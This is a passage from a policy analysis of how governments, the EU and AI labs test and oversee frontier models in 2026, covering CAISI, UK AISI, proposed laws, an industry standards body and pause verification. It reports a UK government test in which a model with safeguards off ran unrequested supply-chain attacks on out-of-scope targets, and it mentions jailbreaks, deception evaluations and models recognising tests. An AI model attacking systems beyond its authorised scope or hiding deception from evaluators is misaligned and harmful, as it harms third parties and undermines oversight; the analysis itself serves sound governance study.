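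The public receives even less information. CAISI used to publish some of its work, including evaluations that found security vulnerabilities in models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. In June 2026, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Later that month, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to ask the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that published findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

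AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, which seems to be at least one exception. For American models, the public mostly has to rely on what the lab chooses to reveal about the government's tests, and a lab can truthfully write that CAISI tested its model even if the results were bad.

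### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued an export-control directive against Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already launched. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, but this directive in effect suspended the model worldwide, and customers lost access for about 18 days.

According to *Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, the directive came from another company's report of a jailbreak, not from a systematic test. The company had told administration officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. A Wall Street Journal headline that Sexton cites attributes the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had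 changed to make the model safe.

Sexton compares Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such order even though he considers it similarly capable. He asks whether the administration was inclined to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Department of War. He doesn't show that it was, and a serious jailbreak can be a good reason to act quickly. But the government had published no standard for suspending a model, so outsiders could not tell whether it acted for safety or political reasons.

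The suspension added nothing to Fable 5's release latency, because the model was already out. Delaying a release costs the lab sales and keeps customers waiting, whereas suspending a released model breaks products and work that already depend on it. A suspension also comes too late to stop anyone who has already used the jailbreak, and it wouldn't work at all for a model whose weights people had downloaded. But officials deciding whether to withdraw a model can consider evidence from real use, such as a jailbreak that earlier testers missed.

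### GPT-5.6's limited preview

The public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was delayed until 9 July, and OpenAI offered only a limited preview before then. The agencies were still designing their framework and had until 1 August to finish it, so there was no set procedure for deciding how long the preview should last or what would end it.

Labs also use limited previews for their own reasons. OpenAI might have chosen a short one anyway, so perhaps only part of the preview counts as delay.

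The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases show that a voluntary system can still cause delays. A lab that needs the government's goodwill, or fears an export-control directive, may find it hard to refuse an informal request. It also can't plan for such a request the way it can for a 30-day review.

### UK AISI and the test of GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's budget is about eight times that of CAISI, which the US government allocates $10 million a year, according to AP. UK AISI has also continued to publish findings on the newest American models.

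UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were switched off for the test. The testers gave Astra cyber tasks in a fully simulated environment and checked whether it attacked only the targets it was allowed to. In 29.2% of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on in order to reach them) on targets outside that scope, without being asked. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

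These figures don't measure how often the public version would do the same, because that version has its safeguards on. They matter for internal use, where labs often run models with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. A lab that looked only at whether Astra was better at hacking than Sol could miss that it was also much more likely to attack the wrong target.

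UK AISI reported the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI's first customers got Astra. OpenAI may well have heard the result earlier, but those customers had to decide whether to use the model without knowing it.

### Who gets to test first

The White House asked labs to let US agencies test new models before foreign institutes did. After that, UK AISI did not receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get new models from either lab. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

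When institutes test a model in a fixed order, a lab may skip the second test even if nobody bans it. If the lab allows 30 days for checks and the US agencies use all of them, a two-week British test afterwards delays the release by the full two weeks, which gives a lab racing its competitors an obvious reason to skip it. The British test would add no delay if it ran at the same time as the US tests.

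The US government may reasonably want to be the first to know about a model that can break into well-protected systems, and letting a second government test it creates another place from which the model or the findings could leak. But excluding that government's institute has serious drawbacks. The institute has about eight times CAISI's budget and publishes its findings, while CAISI has stopped publishing on American models. If both had access, they could also check each other's work, which is especially useful when a result depends on how skilfully the testers use the model.

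### What the EU can do

The European Union has stronger legal powers than either institute. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a lab and run its own evaluation of the model, with access through an API or other means, including source code. If a lab breaks the rules or an evaluation raises serious concerns about large-scale risk, the Commission can require the lab to fix the problem, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine the lab up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

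The EU AI Act requires labs to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models and to notify the European Commission when a model passes a set amount of training computation. It doesn't require them to submit the finished model for testing or wait for approval before release. A lab decides for itself that it has met its obligations, releases the model, and faces the consequences if the Commission disagrees.

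The rules therefore add few days to a normal release, though they may lead a cautious lab to do more testing or launch later in Europe. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, users would lose a working model, as they did with Fable 5. The main difference is that the AI Act sets out the grounds for intervention in advance, and a lab can challenge the decision in court.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

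Sexton wants the United States to go further and require a judgment on whether each frontier model is safe before its release. Either CAISI or private assessors licensed by the government would make that judgment, and a model that failed could not go on sale. He objects that the FRONTIER Act, despite its licensed verifiers and emergency orders, never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

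OpenAI proposed a weaker requirement in a June 2026 blueprint, which Khan (2026) analyses in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but could only recommend changes. The lab would publish the findings and its response, then make its own decision. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the lab could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that this would work more like a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure requirement than like a gate.

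Two other proposals fall between these positions. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the NSA review covered models before release or after a substantial change. According to MeriTalk, the lab would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill would rely on regular outside evaluations and let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model.

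| Proposal | Can the government block a release? | If testing isn't finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | No | The lab can release |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No | The lab can release |
| American AI Security Act | Yes, through the NSA's recommendations | After 30 days and a possible 30 more, the lab can release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Yes, if a judge agrees that the risk is near-term and very large | The government would still need a court order to stop the release |
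| Third Way | Yes, if the model fails its evaluation | Not specified, though decisions should be time-bound |

### Staffing

All the mandatory designs need testers who can keep up with the labs. If five leading labs each released a flagship model every 55 days, a new one would arrive about every 11 days. The government would then be reviewing about three models at a time if each review took 30 days, and five or six if each took 60 days.

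CAISI couldn't do this on its current budget. Even if it spent all of its $10 million on these reviews, it would have about $300,000 for each flagship. Sexton puts the budget at $15 million, which would allow about $450,000 each. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, or about $3 million per flagship. Khan notes that running tests uses relatively little computing power, so the main costs would be specialists, whom AI companies pay very well, and secure computers for classified work. The unit also needs a stable leader. Its director left within days of being hired in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has been filling in.

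If the testers fall behind, a safe model might sit in a queue for months under Third Way's plan. Sexton himself points out that the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. Under OpenAI's plan, a dangerous model could instead be released untested. Khan criticises this default because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Gottheimer's bill has the same weakness, although the lab might have to wait 60 days first.

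Khan suggests giving a late review a limited extension rather than automatically allowing the model's release. This seems a sensible compromise, particularly if the testers have already found signs of a dangerous capability. It would also give labs a stronger reason to lobby for a well-funded CAISI, because a late review would delay their products instead of letting them launch untested.

More money won't help if nobody knows what to measure. Khan points out that there are no agreed tests for loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop such tests with the labs. Some cooperation is unavoidable because much of the expertise is in the labs, but whoever writes the tests largely decides which models count as dangerous. Khan would let the labs contribute but have CAISI publish the methods and make the final decisions.

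### Secrecy

Secrecy is most harmful when the tester can't block a release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a lab that ignored CAISI's advice would mainly risk embarrassment, which depends on people reading the findings, and liability if something went badly wrong. The blueprint improves on the June order by requiring the lab to publish the findings. However, a lab that writes its own summary can choose what to emphasise, so CAISI should be free to publish its conclusion too.

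A government veto makes secret findings harder to ignore, but it creates a fairness problem. If the NSA blocked a model for classified reasons, the lab might not be able to challenge the evidence, and its customers couldn't tell whether the decision was reasonable. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls more generally for verifiable evidence over faith in institutions. A government could partly meet that demand by publishing its decision, the type of danger and the standard it applied, and by giving the details to a judge with a security clearance.

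### Political misuse

A government that can stop a release can use that power to punish a company it dislikes or help one it favours. Sexton acknowledges this risk in his proposal. It is already a practical concern, because officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told AP. Critics fear the arrangement could soften or suppress the unit's findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring the unit more influence and money.

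OpenAI's design seems safer in this respect, since a lab could ignore a politically motivated recommendation. But it would leave the government's export-control powers in place, and officials used those powers against Fable 5 without any testing law. Sexton argues that the White House already has a veto in practice, so the choice is whether to set rules for its use.

Anthropic's draft bill would set the strictest limits on the government's power to block a model. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block one, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic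 has an obvious interest in these limits after what happened to Fable 5, but they would also be a good safeguard for any lab in conflict with a future administration.

It has two drawbacks. The threshold is high enough that many models a careful tester would want to hold back for more work would probably pass. A judge can stop an unjustified order but can't make the Commerce Department act against a company the president likes. Publishing the test results would help with the second, because favouritism is harder when everyone can compare the findings for similar models.

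### Prospects in Congress

The Senate is working on its own version. In September 2026, negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters.

The incoming Democratic majorities are more likely than Trump to favour binding rules. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Lau and colleagues give Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. A mandatory test would therefore need either Trump's signature or a substantial number of Republican votes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For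 AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), frontier safety rules have support in both parties, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

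## An industry-funded standards body sets and runs the tests

The labs wouldn't need to wait for Congress if they paid for a common tester themselves. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body to write common tests for frontier models and either run them or approve others to do so. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator.

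Competitors including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the plan within two days, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". But it stalled in the White House, and by September three labs were planning a version without a federal supervisor.

### What Hassabis proposed

The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold on them. A model that reached the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The FRONTIER Act instead counts the computing operations used in training. Benchmarks are a better guide to what a model can do, but a lab only learns the scores once it has a model to test, so it might find out late that it needs a review.

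Hassabis wants the body to update the thresholds as AI improves. If they rose with the frontier, a model that needed a review in 2026 might not need one in 2028, even though it could still help someone make a weapon. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for each serious danger.

The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but Hassabis doesn't promise them a majority, so the labs could hold most of the seats. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) points out that FINRA, by contrast, must have more public governors than industry governors.

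Industry would provide most of the money for highly skilled staff and the computing power that large-scale testing needs. This funding is the plan's main practical advantage over CAISI. If five leading labs split the $100 million a year that Sexton wants for government testing, each would pay $20 million a year, which they could easily afford.

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk areas. Where national security is involved, the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories. Hassabis suggests testing agents for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails. He also wants the assessments to check for good practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's reasoning in readable text. Outside evaluators already rely on that text to spot deception, and they couldn't do so if a lab trained a model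 to reason in a form nobody could follow.

At first, the body would consult the labs when writing its tests. Later it would develop its own secret tests, so that labs could not train their models to pass them.

### From voluntary review to market access

At first, labs would voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The table assumes a planned launch ten days after the lab chooses a release candidate and a review that takes the full 30 days.

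| | Voluntary stage | Compulsory stage |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Test findings | A pass or a fail |
| Who decides on the release | The lab | The body, for the US market |
| After a bad result | The lab can fix the model, wait or release it anyway | The lab must fix the model and pass before releasing it in the US |
| Delay | 20 days if the lab waits for the results, plus any repairs it chooses to make | 20 days, plus repairs and retesting until the model passes |

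Hassabis doesn't say who would decide whether the tests are good enough to become compulsory. The body itself shouldn't, because compulsory tests would give it more power. He also sets no deadline for a verdict and describes no appeal, so a lab whose model failed because of a faulty test might have no quick remedy. He doesn't say whether the body would publish its findings while testing is voluntary. If it didn't, the public would learn as little as it now does from CAISI.

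The government's own 30-day review could lengthen the wait. If the standards body started only after the government had finished, the two reviews could take 60 days, longer than the roughly 55 days between one lab's flagship releases in early 2026.

### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA makes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. It is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains.

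Brokers obey FINRA because the law gives them little choice. With few exceptions, the Securities Exchange Act requires firms that trade securities for the public to register with the SEC and join a registered association, which in practice is nearly always FINRA. A firm that dislikes a fine can't leave without giving up most of its business.

The SEC supervises FINRA. It approves most changes to FINRA's rules, can amend them, and hears appeals from members whom FINRA has punished. Those members can then go to a federal court. This supervision protects members from a body in which their competitors have seats, and it gives the public some protection against lenient rules.

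Supervision may also be legally required. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because that would let a private body use government power unchecked. A standards body with the legal power to keep models off the US market would face the same argument.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's body | The labs' September plan |
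|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms take part? | Yes, by law | Not at first; later, to enter the US market | No law requires it, and membership rules are unsettled |
| Supervisor | SEC | The federal government, through an agency he doesn't name | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first; later, exclusion from the US market | Unsettled |

Even with all of these supports, FINRA would be an imperfect precedent. It mostly supervises firms and the people who work for them, and doesn't test each new stock to decide whether it is safe to sell. Hassabis's standards body would have to make that kind of decision about every frontier model.

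Its findings would also be more sensitive than FINRA's. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were senior AI officials at the NSA and NIST, note that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset. A body with early access to every lab's best model would be a prime target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest agreeing on three levels of disclosure before the first dangerous finding: unclassified ratings, confidential findings for the lab, and classified details of what the model can do. That would at least give the public a rating and stop officials from classifying everything by default.

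### The plan loses its federal supervisor

Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end" and had heard "very positive" signals from the administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

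The administration drafted an executive order. The draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, wrote that Zuckerberg had reportedly also advised Trump against the idea. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

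The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already in talks before 12 September, when Amodei published his call to pace the frontier. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the labs meant to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

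According to 李, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing before a model's deployment
- set rules for how labs report safety and security incidents
- spell out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to add to CAISI's tests because they doubted CAISI had the resources to keep up. If SAFA only wrote standards and certified auditors, it would leave out the central part of Hassabis's plan, a common test of each model before release. The labs also had not set out how SAFA would enforce its standards (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

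The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, Biden's science adviser Arati Prabhakar and Trump's former AI adviser Sriram Krishnan. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano were candidates for scientific adviser, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and METR accepts free access to labs' models. Few people both know enough about frontier testing to do the scientific adviser's job and have no ties to a lab.

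An aggregator claimed in October that SAFA had launched, but none of the three labs appears to have confirmed it. As of early December 2026, SAFA is best treated as a plan. It could still meet its own target of early 2027, but Hassabis's original target of a federally supervised body by the end of 2026 will almost certainly not be met.

### The White House Accord's auditors

The existing agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Zuckerberg and Huang had both opposed a new federal body before their companies, Meta and Nvidia, accepted this voluntary pact. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* lists its four commitments. Each company should monitor its models with internal controls during training and deployment, put an internal team in charge of those controls, have an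 outside party assess them, and name an independent board committee to receive reports from the internal team and the outside assessor.

The outside party therefore assesses the company's safety practices and reports to the board. It doesn't have to test or approve a particular model before release, so the Accord doesn't delay launches.

On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee review compliance by then. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it decides what the auditor should check.

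Nobody certifies these auditors. Desai (2026), an auditor writing in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by an auditor, argues that a credible market protects firms that do the work properly from competitors that don't. Both authors work for firms that would benefit from rules for auditors, but their concern is reasonable, because a lab that can hire anyone will be tempted to hire someone undemanding. SAFA's plan to certify auditors would help with this, but that certification doesn't exist.

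The Accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Those meetings, which would include Meta and Nvidia, could take over some of SAFA's work. They might also give the labs some protection from antitrust law. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this could be the most important part of the document, because a lawsuit already accuses four of the labs of illegally agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

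According to the text, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until then, the only consequence for a company that breaks its promise is embarrassment. About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in October that voluntary commitments are not enough, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported. They want an international body to set standards for containing models with advanced cyber abilities and keep a register of serious incidents.

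### Amodei's alternative

Amodei would give the decision to the government. Axios compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it in the United States. From its first day, Amodei's agency could block a model's release, with no voluntary stage.

On 30 November he published a second essay on pacing the frontier. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, he suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs and government authority to block training as well as releases. He also suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. The pause would cover internal use, which a test before public release misses.

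Anthropic's own draft bill is much more cautious. The government would have to convince a judge that a model is dangerous, whereas an agency like the FAA makes the manufacturer show that its product is safe. Anthropic may have chosen the narrower power because Congress is more likely to accept it, or because the government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June.

A federal agency has two advantages over a body that labs join by choice. It doesn't depend on the labs' money, and its rules apply even to labs that would rather not take part. As Amodei put it, "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

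Amodei's plan for a new agency needs a law, and he himself complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. Three labs could start a standards body in months. Congress would have to create the agency, which would then have to write its rules and compete with the labs for staff.

Public money alone would not make the agency independent either. The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers do much of its certification work, because they know the designs best. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, it drew heavy criticism for relying on Boeing in this way. An AI agency would be short of experts too, and might rely on the labs' tests.

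Hassabis's compulsory stage and Amodei's agency might be similar in practice. If the law required models to pass the tests and a federal agency could overrule the standards body, the main difference would be who employs and pays the testers. Altman's proposal is further from both. He wants an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify countries as well as companies. Those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets.

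### Capture by the labs that pay

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A standards body that depends on the labs for both funding and access to their models would be especially vulnerable to it.

Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement to credit rating, in which the company that issues a bond pays the agency that rates it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, partly because an issuer could switch to a more lenient agency. A single standards body would avoid this problem because labs could not go elsewhere. If SAFA only certified auditors, the problem would return, because each lab could pick the most lenient one.

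A further weakness of a voluntary body is that labs can stop paying or stop sending models. Suppose that, a week before launch, the body reported that a founding lab's new flagship model was too dangerous to release. The lab could call the tests unreliable and leave. The staff would know this when they wrote the report, and could feel pressure to soften it.

The proposal's supporters can reply that public members on the board would guard against such pressure. FINRA's rule on public governors is a real safeguard, but Nguyen and colleagues cite concerns about "composition drift", in which the public members develop conflicts of interest of their own. Their main remedy is to divide the work according to who pays:

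| Task | Who should pay for it or do it |
|---|---|
| Define what "safe" and "tested" mean | Funders with no money from AI companies |
| Build shared testing software and equipment | The labs, through an engineering body such as MLCommons |
| Evaluate the models | Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND |

They also want each lab to commit money and model access together for several years, including access to models it uses only internally. This is probably their most useful suggestion, because it would prevent a lab from punishing a bad report by withdrawing either one. The labs could agree to this by contract now. Paying for the definitions with money from neutral sources also looks feasible, since writing standards costs far less than testing models. It is less clear who would fund the evaluations themselves, if not the labs or a government.

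Still, a contract wouldn't replace a supervisor with the power to change the body's rules. Under SAFA, the public would have to trust three competitors to write strict rules for themselves, and all three would face the incentives that distort a lab's own release decision.

### Costs for smaller developers

Companies that capture a standards body can also make its rules too strict, if the burden falls mainly on competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made this objection to Amodei's plan in November. He argued that large labs with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models businesses now build. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

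Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from startups and universities. That answers much of Sacks's objection, as long as the threshold stays high. But safety advocates also worry about some smaller models, especially downloadable ones whose safeguards users can remove.

The exemption helps less when a small company reaches the frontier, because it would face the same 30-day review as Google with fewer lawyers and less cash to get through the wait. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would avoid this by covering only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. But a small developer's dangerous model would not be covered. Since the danger comes from what the model can do, Hassabis's approach seems better, provided the body charges fees in proportion to revenue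 and reviews small developers' models as fast as everyone else's.

Who writes the rules may matter more than the fees. Under the September plan, Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face evaluation in the first round. If their models became capable enough, though, they could later have to meet SAFA standards three competitors had designed around their own products. Open-source developers might be asked for monitoring that only a lab with its own servers can do. Cohere's later conduct suggests participation was a large part of its complaint. In November it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits signatories to common technical standards and some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

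### Tests that go stale

Hassabis suggests revising the tests about every quarter. At the pace of early 2026, five leading labs would release about eight flagships between revisions, so a test could be out of date for the later ones. Labs would also help write the first versions, so they would know what the tests contain and their models could score well without being any safer.

Secret tests would reduce this problem, but the body could only write them once it had enough expertise. They also wouldn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

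Nguyen and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet certify a model with much confidence. They want the body to certify a lab's procedures and continuous monitoring, and to describe its early evaluations as provisional. This suits models that change after release, but it has the same gap as the FRONTIER Act's verification, because a lab with good procedures can still produce a dangerous model.

The body could reasonably make release depend on some tests but not yet on others. Tests for cyber skills give fairly concrete results, such as whether a model broke into a system, and a bad result could justify holding back a release. Tests for deception are much less settled, and making them a condition of sale too early would block some safe models and give false reassurance about some unsafe ones.

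### Chinese labs and downloadable models

Hassabis's framework would apply to any frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights are open or closed. Treating open and closed models alike at the testing stage makes sense, but developers can't recall copies of an open model after release. His plan for labs to fix serious vulnerabilities after release would therefore do little for open models, so the body would need to test in advance how easily someone could remove their safeguards.

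Foreign labs would have a commercial reason to take part once they had to pass the tests to enter the US market. Before then, Chinese labs would gain little from showing an unreleased model to an American body that works with federal agencies. Yet checking their models is becoming more important. Fortune (2026) reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot surprised the industry with its Kimi K3 model within a week of Hassabis's essay.

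Even friendly governments may be reluctant to accept a body funded by American industry as the judge of international standards. Nguyen and colleagues expect this of the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan, and recommend reserving seats for them. The administration's block on early access for UK AISI, which it lifted on 11 October, probably added to their reluctance. The Paris call shows some interest in common standards elsewhere, but none of the American government, the Chinese government, Google or Meta had signed it by the time Canada announced its support.

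Testing American models is worthwhile even if Chinese labs don't take part, since most of the frontier models that Americans use come from American companies. But their absence limits what a US body can achieve. If a Chinese lab published the weights of a dangerous model in China, the body could test it afterwards, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and American cloud companies could refuse to host it. Many businesses would then avoid the model, but anyone with enough computing power could still download and run it.

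## Verifying that labs have paused or slowed development

Pause verification is how outsiders could confirm that labs have stopped or slowed the kinds of development they agreed to limit. If enough labs kept to it, a pause could stop the next dangerous model from being built, in China or anywhere else, whereas a standards body can only test a model once it exists.

Inspectors would check a lab's conduct rather than its models' capabilities. A lab could keep every rule of a training pause and still sell a model that helps people make weapons, if it finished that model before the pause began. Another lab could break the pause without ever releasing anything harmful. Proof of compliance is therefore no evidence that a lab's models are safe, and someone still has to test them. Inspectors would also work continuously from the day the limit took effect, whether or not the lab had a release candidate.

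As of early December 2026, no such agreement was in force, though many people inside the labs had asked for the means to make one.

### The calls of 2026

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. If models eventually build their successors without people, their abilities could grow faster than anyone can learn to control them. Anthropic therefore wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and expected to use that option itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

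Anthropic also said that a credible pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. The agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. A single lab could pause immediately, but Anthropic thought this would mostly change which lab was in front.

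Anthropic acknowledged that a pause or slowdown would be hard to verify. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, the chips and data have many other uses, and a lab that secretly kept training could take the lead. The company cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, as evidence that countries can verify limits on a complex technology. But such arrangements took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think there is that much time.

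A month later, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. In one version, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the statement, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or pause. The signatories wanted governments to have the means to slow or pause development before deciding whether to use them. They also said that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both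 gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of what they consider the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety went further, calling on the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Embedded evaluators would come first, because he sees them as the key to verifying any later promise. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*,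 he thought companies should set voluntary standards in parallel with legislation rather than wait for it, and that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed the practices it claimed.

Amodei defined pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have done so, without halting development. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with his company's June wish for the option of a pause, unless he meant a pause by democratic countries alone. The blogger thezvi reads him that way in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and wants him to say plainly whether he would favour a pause that included everyone.

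Some critics doubt that labs are sincere when they call for a pause. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus argued Anthropic wanted people to discuss a pause it had no plans to take, with its stock market listing in mind. David Sacks accused the company of asking the government to save people from Anthropic itself. Their suspicion is a good reason to want verification, because a lab's sincerity would matter much less if outsiders could see what it was doing.

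### An announced delay and a verified one

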